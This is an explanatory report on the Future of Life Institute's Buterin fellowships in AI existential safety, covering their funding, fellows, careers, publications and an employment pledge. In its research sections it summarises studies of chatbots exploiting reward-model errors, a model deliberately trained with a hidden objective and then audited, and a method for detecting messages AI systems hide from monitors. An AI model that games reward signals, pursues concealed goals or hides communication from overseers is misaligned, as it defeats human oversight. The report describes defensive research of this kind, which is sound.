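# The Future of Life Institute's fellowships and academic AI safety research

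## What are the Buterin fellowships and the AI Existential Safety Community?

The Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to study how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential, and how to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit organisation, opened them to applicants in 2021 and named them after their donor, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI also keeps the AI Existential Safety Community, a public list of professors and researchers who work on the subject. Both aim to build the field inside universities. Their success depends on whether AI existential safety became a recognised academic specialty, with its own faculty posts, doctoral places, publication venues and regular research funding, and on whether FLI had much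 to do with it.

### FLI as a funder of research

FLI was founded in 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn sits on its board. FLI now puts much of its effort into policy and public campaigning, but it began making research grants early on. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Many prominent AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million. That July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 research teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million over three years. The money came from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving.

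The 2015 programme funded a wide range of projects. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists projects on learning human preferences from behaviour, AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI and human control of autonomous weapons. Only some of the work, such as a project on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, clearly fits what FLI now calls AI existential safety. Still, Open Philanthropy regarded FLI's call for proposals as the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, though it was not a neutral judge because it had helped fund the programme.

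In 2021 Buterin made a much larger gift. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls it a "major unconditional contribution", part of which serves as an endowment. The page does not state the amount, but FLI's tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page leave little doubt about the scale. They show $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, up from less than $500,000 the year before. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* entry cites press reports of a gift of about $665 million in cryptocurrency, which is consistent with the filings.

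FLI could not spend nearly that much on its own programmes. It recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another of $90 million in 2022. In its financial statement for 2022 and 2023, FLI reported $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, and its net assets at the end of that year were $11.6 million. So most of the gift left FLI's books within two years. FLI remains a substantial funder. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charities. It says that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it accepts no money from AI companies.

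The fellowships grew out of a $25 million grant programme that Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, credited to Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community", the people around a cryptocurrency of that name. The $25 million was for several years of work on existential risk of every kind, not just the fellowships, and included projects to improve international cooperation and to develop hopeful visions of the long-term future. FLI planned two branches, with Shiba Inu Grants mainly for research projects and Buterin Fellowships for people. It was also considering summer programmes for high-school students as part of the Buterin Fellowships. The fellowships it launched in October 2021 were narrower, covering only doctoral students and postdocs working on AI existential safety.

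### Why it matters who pays a doctoral student

In computer science and related fields, a doctoral student's stipend commonly comes from a research grant held by the adviser. Sponsors award these grants for particular projects, and the student is expected to work on the funded project or something close to it. A student who wants to study whether a future AI system might deceive the people overseeing it therefore needs an adviser who already has money for that kind of question, or whose funds are flexible enough to cover it. A portable fellowship removes this constraint because the money belongs to the student. She can choose her topic and keep the award if she changes advisers, and the adviser gains a student at no cost to the grant.

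FLI wrote this reasoning into its rules. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page describes the award as being for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, and for existing students who would otherwise have no funding for it. The fuller eligibility text, which the grants directory Granted AI reproduces in its *FLI AI Safety Grants* listing, requires current students to explain in their application why their existing funding does not allow such research. This requirement is sensible because it steers money towards people whose topic would change without it. But it relies on the applicant's own account, and it does not apply to people who have yet to start a doctorate, some of whom would have found an adviser willing to pay for the same work.

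The PhD fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and pays a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Elsewhere, FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions, according to mmfli's 2023 call for applications, *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*. Fellows also get a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research costs, and invitations to events where they can meet one another. FLI reimburses short-listed candidates' application fees for up to five doctoral programmes. Postdoctoral fellows receive $80,000 a year and a $10,000 research fund, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. Their funding lasts three years, subject to a satisfactory progress report each year. The $40,000 and $80,000 stipends have not changed since the first round.

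FLI asks for fairly little in return. Doctoral fellows must win a place on a PhD programme, work on AI existential safety and have an adviser who confirms support for that work. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI…*, a forum notice, quotes FLI's rule that a student with several advisers needs a confirmation from each, and that a student who changes adviser needs a new one. First-year students face an easier test, which FLI calls an "existence proof". If their department rotates newcomers between research groups, one willing professor is enough. To keep their funding, doctoral fellows then submit a progress report of about one page each summer. Postdocs need a similar commitment from a mentor, which Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* listing says must be in writing. Fellows also promise to give away half their pay if they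 join certain AI companies within two years of finishing.

The adviser's confirmation may be a weak safeguard, because a professor gives up very little by signing and gains a student whom somebody else pays for. A signature shows that the adviser does not object to the topic, but it is much weaker evidence that the adviser knows the subject or will supervise the work well. A one-page report is unlikely to reveal whether they do.

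### What counts as AI existential safety research

FLI defines AI existential safety research as two kinds of work. The first is research that analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which kinds of research could reduce that risk. FLI describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", such as human extinction. The second is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the existential risk from "highly impactful AI technology" to "extremely low levels".

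The technical part includes work on giving AI systems objectives that do not reward dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing large amounts of resources. FLI says it values work on preventing self-driving cars from colliding but considers it outside the fellowship's scope, because a car crash is not an existential catastrophe. It treats work on making AI systems generally more competent the same way. Either kind of work can still qualify if the researcher does it as part of a coherent plan for applying it to existential risk.

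Under that clause, interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside an AI model, counts as AI existential safety research only to the extent that it helps people judge whether the system's future behaviour could be catastrophic. Two students could run nearly the same experiment and only one of them would qualify, depending on the argument that connects the experiment to extinction. FLI therefore requires applicants to make that argument in a research statement of up to three pages, which has to give a technical specification of the project and then discuss why it would reduce existential risk.

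The definition leaves room for dissent. An applicant may propose to argue that an existing list of technical problems is misguided, and FLI counts that as a contribution. But the definition does not draw a sharp boundary around the field. Anyone who wants to count papers or professors in AI existential safety has to decide case by case whether the connecting argument is there, and reasonable people will disagree.

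### Selection and the size of each class

The first call set deadlines of 29 October for doctoral applicants and 5 November for postdocs, with no geographic restrictions on applicants or their universities (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*). FLI received almost 100 applications from 18 countries (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*). An outside panel of 25 academics selected eight doctoral fellows and one postdoc, about one in eleven applicants. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) introduced the fellows.

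Most of the nine had projects in mainstream machine learning. Stephen Casper at MIT, for example, planned to work on interpretable and robust AI, and Xin Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without causing harm in the process. Zhijing Jin, at the Max Planck Institute, proposed to connect language processing with the study of causality. The postdoc, Nisan Stiennon, worked further from the mainstream on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Five of the nine were at the University of California, Berkeley.

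Later classes were much smaller.

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 |

An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page listed 15 doctoral fellows, including three in the class of 2023, and had no class of 2026. FLI has since added a 2026 class of three. Two are new to the page, Joie Zhang at the University of Washington and Lisa Thiergart at Oxford. The third, Yawen Duan, was previously listed in the 2023 class at Cambridge and is now listed at Oxford. FLI lists no postdoctoral fellow for 2026, although it accepted postdoctoral applications until 5 January of that year.

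The programme is small, with 21 people in five classes. Stipends for all 17 doctoral students, at the full rate for five years, would total $3.4 million before tuition and research funds. One person who helped review doctoral applications, writing in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential…*, found most of them outstanding and thought FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards, so a shortage of good candidates does not seem to explain its size. The same reviewer noticed that most applications came from a handful of universities. The winners are concentrated too, with six of the 17 doctoral fellows listed at Berkeley and three at Oxford.

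### How the community works

Students need a supervisor to make use of a fellowship, and the community helps them find one. Any professor or researcher who works on AI existential safety may apply to join. FLI considers applications three times a year and automatically admits every Buterin fellow. FLI's *AI Existential Safety Community* page currently lists 64 faculty members and a larger number of other researchers, each with a profile. Most of the faculty are computer scientists, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon, but some work in ethics and law. Tegmark is also listed.

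For professors, the main benefit of membership is that their students and postdocs can apply for Buterin funding, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertises as "free students & postdocs". In 2025, every member could also request up to $3,000 a year to visit other members or attend an event on AI existential safety, if no other travel funding was available. Members who took the money had to submit a short report afterwards to remain eligible for more. FLI also invites members to conferences and workshops.

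FLI tells prospective fellows to use the list to find a faculty mentor, though it does not require the adviser to be on it. Applicants with no contacts in the field can at least see which professors have volunteered to be named and what they study. In 2023, FLI also invited short-listed doctoral candidates to an information session about research groups that would suit their work.

It is hard to measure how much the directory added, but it did replace something worse. According to *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential…*, people previously relied on "hard-to-find google sheets", which left it unclear whether the researchers named there wanted the association. The writer also credits FLI for a meeting with Victor Veitch, a professor at the University of Chicago, which led to joint applications for postdoctoral grants. This is one member's testimony, in a post written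 to thank FLI, but the point about consent seems right. Professors who apply to appear on a public list under the words "existential safety" show colleagues and students that they accept the association, which a stranger's spreadsheet could not show.

A listing does not show how much of a professor's work concerns AI existential safety. Joining takes little effort and can help professors find students with funding, so some members may have only a passing interest. Because fellows join automatically, part of any growth in membership comes from FLI's own awards.

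### The 2026 pause

FLI took no fellowship applications in the autumn of 2026. On its *Fellowships* page, it describes this as a pause "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction", gives no date for a decision, and advises prospective applicants to plan accordingly. The pause also covers a separate US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship, which had shared the technical fellowship's deadline of 21 November 2025. FLI praises the fellows' "deep and lasting impact" and says it is immensely proud of them, but gives no further reason for the pause.

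## What have the fellows published, and where did they go?

The table lists the 21 fellows FLI has named and the latest post that a personal, university or employer page confirms for each. A dash means that no such page confirms a post. Most of the research topics come from FLI's profiles of the fellows.

| Fellow | Class | University | Main research topic | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
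| Usman Anwar | 2022 | Cambridge | Learning constraints from behaviour | Final-year PhD student |
| Stephen Casper | 2022 | MIT | Interpretable and robust AI | Assistant professor, Harvard |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | 2022 | ETH Zurich | Safe reinforcement learning | – |
| Erik Jenner | 2022 | Berkeley | Aligning very powerful AI systems | Google DeepMind |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Max Planck and ETH Zurich | Language processing and causality | Assistant professor, Toronto |
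| Erik Jones | 2022 | Berkeley | Robustness of future systems | Anthropic |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | Berkeley | Alignment and robustness | xAI, while finishing PhD |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | Berkeley | Whether learned objectives stay reliable | Anthropic |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Cooperation between AI agents | Redwood Research |
| Kayo Yin | 2023 | Berkeley | Interpretability and signed languages | PhD student |
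| Luke Bailey | 2024 | Stanford | Robustness | PhD student |
| Angira Sharma | 2024 | Oxford | Robust and interpretable AI | – |
| Samyak Jain | 2025 | Berkeley | – | – |
| Jared Moore | 2025 | Stanford | Social reasoning and deception | PhD student |
| Yawen Duan | 2026 | Oxford | Technical AI governance | PhD student and Safe AI Forum researcher |
| Lisa Thiergart | 2026 | Oxford | – | – |
| Joie Zhang | 2026 | Washington | – | – |
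| Nisan Stiennon (postdoc) | 2022 | Berkeley | Agent foundations | – |
| Peter S. Park (postdoc) | 2023 | MIT | – | – |
| Ekdeep Singh Lubana (postdoc) | 2024 | – | – | – |
| Nandi Schoots (postdoc) | 2024 | Oxford | – | – |

Of the 17 doctoral fellows, four work at AI companies, two are professors, one works at a non-profit and five are still studying. The current positions of the other five are unconfirmed. FLI named three of those five as fellows in 2025 or 2026, so those three are probably still students. Sharma's case is confusing because the University of Oxford's *Angira Sharma* page gives a leaving date of October 2024, the year of her award. No fellow has a confirmed government job, although Casper did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. The postdocs' current posts are all unconfirmed.

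FLI's first class included four doctoral students at Berkeley, and all four now work at AI companies. Treutlein has been at Anthropic since 2024, according to *Johannes Treutlein*, a profile by MATS, the mentored AI safety programme he attended before his doctorate. Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) lists Jones as a researcher at Anthropic, and Pan says he works on safety at xAI. None of the other fellows has a confirmed job at such a company. Berkeley is close to offices of all three companies, which may partly explain this, but four people are too few to separate the effect of location from that of advisers or interests.

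Treutlein and Jenner also moved to companies early. Both were due to start their doctorates in 2022, so Treutlein moved after roughly two years and Jenner after roughly two and a half. FLI had been prepared to fund them for five years.

Many of the fellows were already working in AI safety when FLI chose them. Pan had a paper on misspecified rewards at a leading machine learning conference in 2022, the year he started his doctorate. FLI's *Stephen Casper* profile and its profiles of Chen, Jenner and Bailey show that all four had previously worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Some fellows also had other funding. Bailey credits a Stanford fellowship alongside FLI's in *Luke Bailey*. The fellows' later work on AI safety is therefore weak evidence that FLI changed their direction.

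### Zhijing Jin's path to a professorship

Jin is the clearest case of a fellow becoming a supervisor. When FLI chose her in 2022, she was a doctoral student in Germany and Switzerland. She planned to use causal inference, a set of methods for working out what causes what, to make language models more robust and easier to explain. In July 2024 her institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, announced in *Zhijing Jin will become Assistant Professor at the University of Toronto* that she would start the following year. She received her doctorate that year, and the University of Toronto's *New faculty spotlight* gave her starting date as July 2025.

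Zhijing Jin now leads the Jinesis AI Lab. In *Zhijing Jin*, she describes a team in Toronto, another in Europe and a third of collaborators around the world, with several million in funding. She is a faculty member of FLI's AI Existential Safety Community, whose members' students could apply for Buterin funding before the 2026 pause.

Jin would probably have become a professor without FLI. She has written more than 80 papers, according to Acceleration Consortium's *Zhijing Jin*, and she won several awards for young researchers and a second PhD fellowship, this one from Open Philanthropy. FLI may have had more influence on her choice of subject. Her recent work includes defences against tampering with AI models and studies of how groups of AI agents behave, and she cites "catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment" among her reasons for doing it. But in a 2022 description preserved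 in the Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* profile, she already connected her research to aligning AI systems with human values. Schmidt Sciences has since funded her through a programme on trustworthy AI. It's therefore hard to say how much of any shift in her research is due to FLI.

Casper has also become a professor, but at a school of public policy. Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper* also lists an affiliation with Harvard's engineering school. It is fairly clear that FLI supported his doctorate, since the Buterin fellowship supported his work, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025).

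### What the research found

Casper, Chen and Anwar all worked on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper about the method companies then relied on to make chatbots helpful and polite. People compare pairs of answers, and a second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

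Casper and his 31 co-authors reviewed existing research and sorted the method's problems by where they arise. People give mistaken or biased feedback. The reward model can learn the wrong thing even from good feedback, and the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Casper and his co-authors also separated problems that better engineering might solve from those they considered fundamental. For example, people cannot reliably judge answers to questions that are too hard for them, and collecting more judgements does not help. The paper recommended combining the method with other safeguards and having companies disclose how they use it.

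Fellows later worked directly on the exploitation problem. A chatbot trained against a single reward model can keep raising its score while its answers get worse, because it has learned to make errors that the score does not penalise. In a 2024 paper, which Anwar summarises in *Usman Anwar*, he and his colleagues found that using several reward models at once reduced this effect.

At Anthropic, Treutlein worked on a harder version of the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a concealed goal and tested whether other researchers could find it. They first taught the model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward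 models would score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. They searched the training data, provoked the model into behaviour that gave clues to the goal, and used an interpretability technique that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers. Marks and colleagues also compared eight auditing techniques in an unblinded follow-up. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the goal and the auditors knew they were looking for something suspicious. A goal that arose by accident might be harder to find.

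Jin's group studied a different danger, that AI agents which behave acceptably alone may do badly together. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues simulated a village in which five AI agents shared a resource for up to twelve months. In one version the resource was a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch doubled, up to the lake's capacity. The agents could therefore take ten tonnes each per month indefinitely, but if they took much more, the fish died out. The agents chose their catches and then talked to one another.

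Most of the models destroyed the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did worse when the researchers stopped them from communicating, and better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, used a game in which each agent decides how much money to put into a common pot. The pot grows and the agents share it equally, so the group does best if everybody pays in, but each agent does better by letting the others pay. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend their own money to reward contributors or punish free-riders. Some ordinary language models kept up high levels of cooperation. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much less. This was surprising because it meant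 that better reasoning could come with less cooperation. The models are now old, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems, but other researchers can repeat the test on newer ones.

Moore (2025) reported a persuasion experiment that bears more directly on deception. A persuader had to talk a target into choosing one of three proposals. When the persuader was told what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 22% for people. When the persuader had to find this out, the model succeeded 18% of the time and people 29%. People appealed to the target's state of mind about 40% of the time, for instance by asking what the target wanted, while the models did so at most 23% of the time. As with the cooperation games, newer models may well behave differently.

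Not all of this is obviously AI existential safety research. The study of models that overfish a simulated lake is relevant if similar failures among powerful agents could cause a catastrophe, which a researcher has to argue. Moore's 2026 work with SPIRALS, a Stanford group that studies psychological harm from chatbots, examines conversations that feed users' delusions, and its connection to existential safety is even looser. The auditing study fits FLI's definition much more easily, because a powerful system with a hidden goal is one of the main dangers that researchers in the field worry about.

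### FLI's own list of results

FLI's doctoral page lists 15 papers as results of the fellowship. Eleven come from Jin's lab. Casper worked on three of the others, and Duan worked on the remaining one, a survey of AI alignment. Five of the 17 doctoral fellows have a paper on the list, and FLI lists no results for the postdocs.

The publication dates make it less likely that the fellowship funded many of these papers. Eight of Jin's eleven came out in 2025, after she had finished the doctorate that the fellowship supported, and she is not the first author of any of them. Some of the projects may have started earlier, but most look like work from the lab she now runs. FLI could reasonably count that work as a long-term benefit of backing Jin, but that is different from having paid for the research.

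Two other entries probably predate the fellowships. Jin's paper on whether language models understand exceptions to moral rules appeared at NeurIPS 2022, which had a May submission deadline. FLI introduced its first fellows in July, so the researchers must have done most of the work before then, and probably before any fellowship money arrived. FLI's *Yawen Duan* profile now places Duan in the class of 2026. If he took up the award only then, his October 2023 survey came out more than two years earlier.

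That leaves five papers that fall well within a fellow's funded years, Casper's three and two that Jin's group published in 2024. All five had other authors and other sources of support. FLI's list does not show which papers acknowledge the fellowship, and an acknowledgement would prove only that an author had FLI's money at the time, not that the paper depended on it.

The list also leaves out a lot of good work. Pan, who thanks FLI for his funding, has no entry, although he helped create a test of whether AI systems have knowledge that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and a method for removing such knowledge. The list also omits *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda of more than 150 pages that Anwar wrote with 41 others. It sets out 18 challenges and over 200 research questions. The author list on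 Mila's *Alan Chan* page includes Casper, Jenner, Pan and the postdoc Lubana, so five Buterin fellows worked on it. Their collaboration is some of the best evidence that the fellows formed a research community.

FLI's list also omits more recent collaborations. Casper and Jin both list TamperBench among their work. It tests how well safeguards survive when somebody modifies a model whose parameters are freely available. According to FAR.AI's *Stephen Casper* page, the project was published in February 2026 and covered 21 models and nine kinds of attack. Anwar wrote a 2026 paper with Tegmark, FLI's president, on detecting messages that AI systems hide from the people monitoring them. Their method checks whether a message helps its intended recipient with a task more than it helps an outside observer. FLI's list therefore probably overstates the fellowship's role in the work it includes, while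 making the fellowship look less productive overall than it was.

### The employment pledge and the dispute over company jobs

Under FLI's employment pledge, fellows who join certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship give half their gross pay, including any bonuses or stock options, to a charity that they and FLI both approve. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AI at or above human level and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and applies even to jobs on safety teams.

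The stated purpose is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". FLI also asks fellows to confirm they know that it considers such moves "a net negative for humanity".

Four of the first eight doctoral fellows now work at companies on that list, but the pledge probably binds none of them. FLI doesn't say when the pledge began, but its current wording names xAI, which was founded in 2023. The classes of 2022 and 2023 applied in 2021 and 2022, so they could not have agreed to this wording when they applied, and there is no sign of an earlier version. The fellows it does bind are most likely still studying, so nobody yet knows whether it will change where they work.

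The pledge makes a company job less attractive without ruling it out. A researcher who earned $400,000 a year would give away $200,000 and still keep five times the doctoral stipend, before tax. Some terms are also unclear. A student who leaves for a company halfway through a doctorate, as Treutlein and Jenner may have done, has arguably not "completed" the fellowship, and FLI does not explain who would decide whether a company had started to push hard enough for regulation.

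A sensible argument for the pledge is that a researcher who owns shares in an AI company loses money if the company slows down, and a student who hopes to work there may hesitate to criticise it. Skilled safety staff may also help a company go faster by making its products more useful and its conduct look more responsible. Casper follows a similar principle in his own career. His Harvard profile states that he "never has and never will work for big tech" and has never signed an agreement not to criticise an employer.

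The opposing argument is that these companies will build powerful AI whether or not careful people work for them, so it is better to have careful people inside. They can test models before release and change how the company trains them. Treutlein's audit shows how access can help, since the three teams that succeeded could study the model's internals or training data and the one that failed could not. Jenner is on Google DeepMind's main team for technical approaches to existential risk, where he has worked on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which could reveal a dangerous plan.

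Researchers outside the companies can do some of this with freely available models, as TamperBench shows, or they can collaborate with a company. Oesterheld works at Redwood Research, which is not one of the companies FLI names, but he has done much of his recent work with Anthropic, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*. This gives him some of the benefits of working at a company. But outsiders depend on the company's willingness to cooperate, and they cannot decide whether it releases a model.

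Shares are a harder problem for people who defend company jobs. Readers argued about them under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his own move. One commenter who held Anthropic shares thought they had only a tiny influence, but accepted that readers were entitled not to believe this. Even an honest researcher may find it hard to show that money has not affected their judgement. But another comment was that a call to put safety first may be more credible from somebody who stands to lose money by it.

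FLI's blanket judgement is broader than this evidence supports. Whether a particular move does harm depends on what the researcher works on, whom the company would otherwise have hired, and whether safety work there slows dangerous projects or helps them proceed. The fellows' records are not enough to answer those questions. It is easier to see how these moves hinder building a specialty inside universities. Jenner still trains people, having worked with more than a dozen junior researchers through MATS and other programmes, but a company scientist cannot normally admit a doctoral student or create a faculty post.

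## How do the fellowships compare with other ways of training AI safety researchers?

Three other programmes have supported people doing similar work. Like the Future of Life Institute's fellowships, the Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for whole doctorates. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, supports doctoral students who study cooperation problems involving AI systems. MATS trains people outside universities for about twelve weeks.

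| | Buterin fellowships | Open Phil AI Fellowship | CAIF PhD fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2022 to 2026 | 2018 to 2022 | 2025 onwards | Winter 2021–22 onwards |
| People | 21 | 40 | 30 | 446 by early 2026 |
| Length | Five years (postdocs three) | Up to five years | One year, renewable | 10 to 12 weeks, often extended |
| Money per person | Tuition, $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research a year (postdocs $80,000 and $10,000) | Tuition, $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research a year | $7,600 a year in the 2027 round | $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel |
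| Supervisor | University adviser or mentor | University adviser | University adviser | Mentor, often from an AI company or non-profit |
| Selected for | Research plan on AI existential safety | Academic excellence and interest in AI's long-term effects | Research plan on cooperation and AI | Reasoning and research potential |
| Status in December 2026 | Paused | No class since 2022 | Open until 20 December, without living stipends | Running three cohorts a year |

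### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

FLI's doctoral fellowship closely resembled one that Open Philanthropy had been running since 2018. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised a $40,000 stipend, tuition and $10,000 a year for research costs, with a deadline of 29 October 2021. FLI's first doctoral call had the same stipend and deadline. But Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding, whereas FLI requires such students to justify needing more.

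| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Grant total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not published | $1,840,000 |

The grants Open Philanthropy lists add up to about $8.7 million, or $218,000 for each of 40 fellows. The number of fellows is slightly uncertain because Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* refers to four fellows but names five. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives an apparently earlier figure of $1.3 million for five, so one person may have given up the award.

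Applications to Open Philanthropy's fellowship roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the class shrank from seven to four. Open Philanthropy accepted about one applicant in 100 in 2021, compared with one in eleven in FLI's first round. FLI's call was restricted to existential safety, which will put off people with no interest in it, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean FLI's fellows were weaker.

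Open Philanthropy also asked applicants to commit to less than FLI does. According to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, fellows had "a broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy published example topics, mostly about alignment, such as teaching AI systems complicated human goals and making them reliable in unfamiliar situations, but it encouraged applicants to propose others. FLI wants applicants to explain how a project connects to existential risk before it funds the work.

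Many of Open Philanthropy's fellows were doing fairly ordinary machine learning when it chose them. Noam Brown, in the first class, had built an AI system that beat top professionals at poker. Cody Coleman, in the 2020 class, worked on making advanced models cheaper to produce. Catherine, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, wrote in a forum discussion that the fellows were "mostly not" early-career AI safety researchers. Another commenter replied that the case for funding them must then be quite different. That seems right, because a programme like this has to persuade talented people to take up safety, or at least to take it seriously, whereas FLI mostly paid people who had already decided to work on it.

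Nobody seems to have tracked all 40 fellows, but the best-known ones have had very different careers. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI, and Ethan Perez went to Anthropic to work on safety. Aditi Raghunathan and Peter Henderson became professors, at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. Brown went to OpenAI, where he worked on reasoning models, and Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models.

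Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Gomez's research as scaling neural networks "towards trillions of parameters". He was therefore working on more capable AI when he won the award, and it would be a stretch to say that he left AI safety. These are also the conspicuous careers, so they don't show what share of the fellows ended up in safety research.

Open Philanthropy has named no class of fellows since 2022 and does not appear to have said why. It kept funding AI safety, though. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical research in five months, more than four times what it had committed to the fellowship over five classes. It also paid for shorter training, including MATS, according to *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. So it's more likely that Open Philanthropy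 came to prefer other ways of spending the money than that it lost interest in AI safety.

### Five fellows with two funders

Five of the eleven fellows in Open Philanthropy's last class were also in FLI's first class of Buterin fellows: Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Anwar and Jin (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*). The two funders split the cost of these fellows equally. Open Philanthropy calls the five "Postdoctoral Fellows", but this must be a mistake, because its own profiles describe them all as current or incoming doctoral students and FLI lists them as PhD fellows.

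FLI shared the funding of five of its first eight doctoral fellows with Open Philanthropy, so it can't take sole credit for them, and it may not deserve even half. Open Philanthropy had chosen the same people for its own fellowship and would quite possibly have paid for them in full without FLI. FLI's half of the five stipends and research funds comes to $625,000 over five years. Adding that would have brought Open Philanthropy's 2022 class to about $2.5 million before the extra tuition, not much more than it had committed to its 2019 class. If it would have paid, FLI's share mainly left Open Philanthropy with more money for other things.

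The overlap also weakens some of the best evidence for the Buterin fellowships, since it includes Jin and most of the papers on FLI's list of results. Casper, Jones and Pan are the stronger cases for FLI in that class because Open Philanthropy did not co-fund them.

### CAIF's support for students and laboratories

CAIF has a narrower focus than FLI. It funds work on how AI systems interact with one another or with groups of people, especially when their goals differ. Jin's simulated villages would fit this focus. CAIF generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person, which would rule out much research on reward models.

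The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has cut back its support for doctoral students over three rounds. In the first, which closed in October 2024, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses and covered tuition where a student needed it. It topped up existing stipends, so a student who already had $25,000 could get another $15,000. The foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduced 16 fellows, chosen from 177 applications.

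The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reported 14 fellows from 240 applications in the second round. All the fellows got money for conferences and computing, but only "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants (which would be two or three people), got help with living costs.

The third round of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s PhD fellowship doesn't cover living stipends or tuition. According to *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, each fellow gets $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for "wellbeing and productivity", which can include exercise. Fellows can also apply for small equipment grants and attend CAIF's events. This may be useful to a student who already has a funded place, but it doesn't cover living costs, so it can't free a student from relying on an adviser's grant as a Buterin fellowship can.

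CAIF also funds research directly. By December 2024, it listed twelve grants to university researchers, worth roughly $3 million in total. One grant of $293,574 went to Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington for work that included GovSim, the simulation Jin's group had used, in which villagers share a lake.

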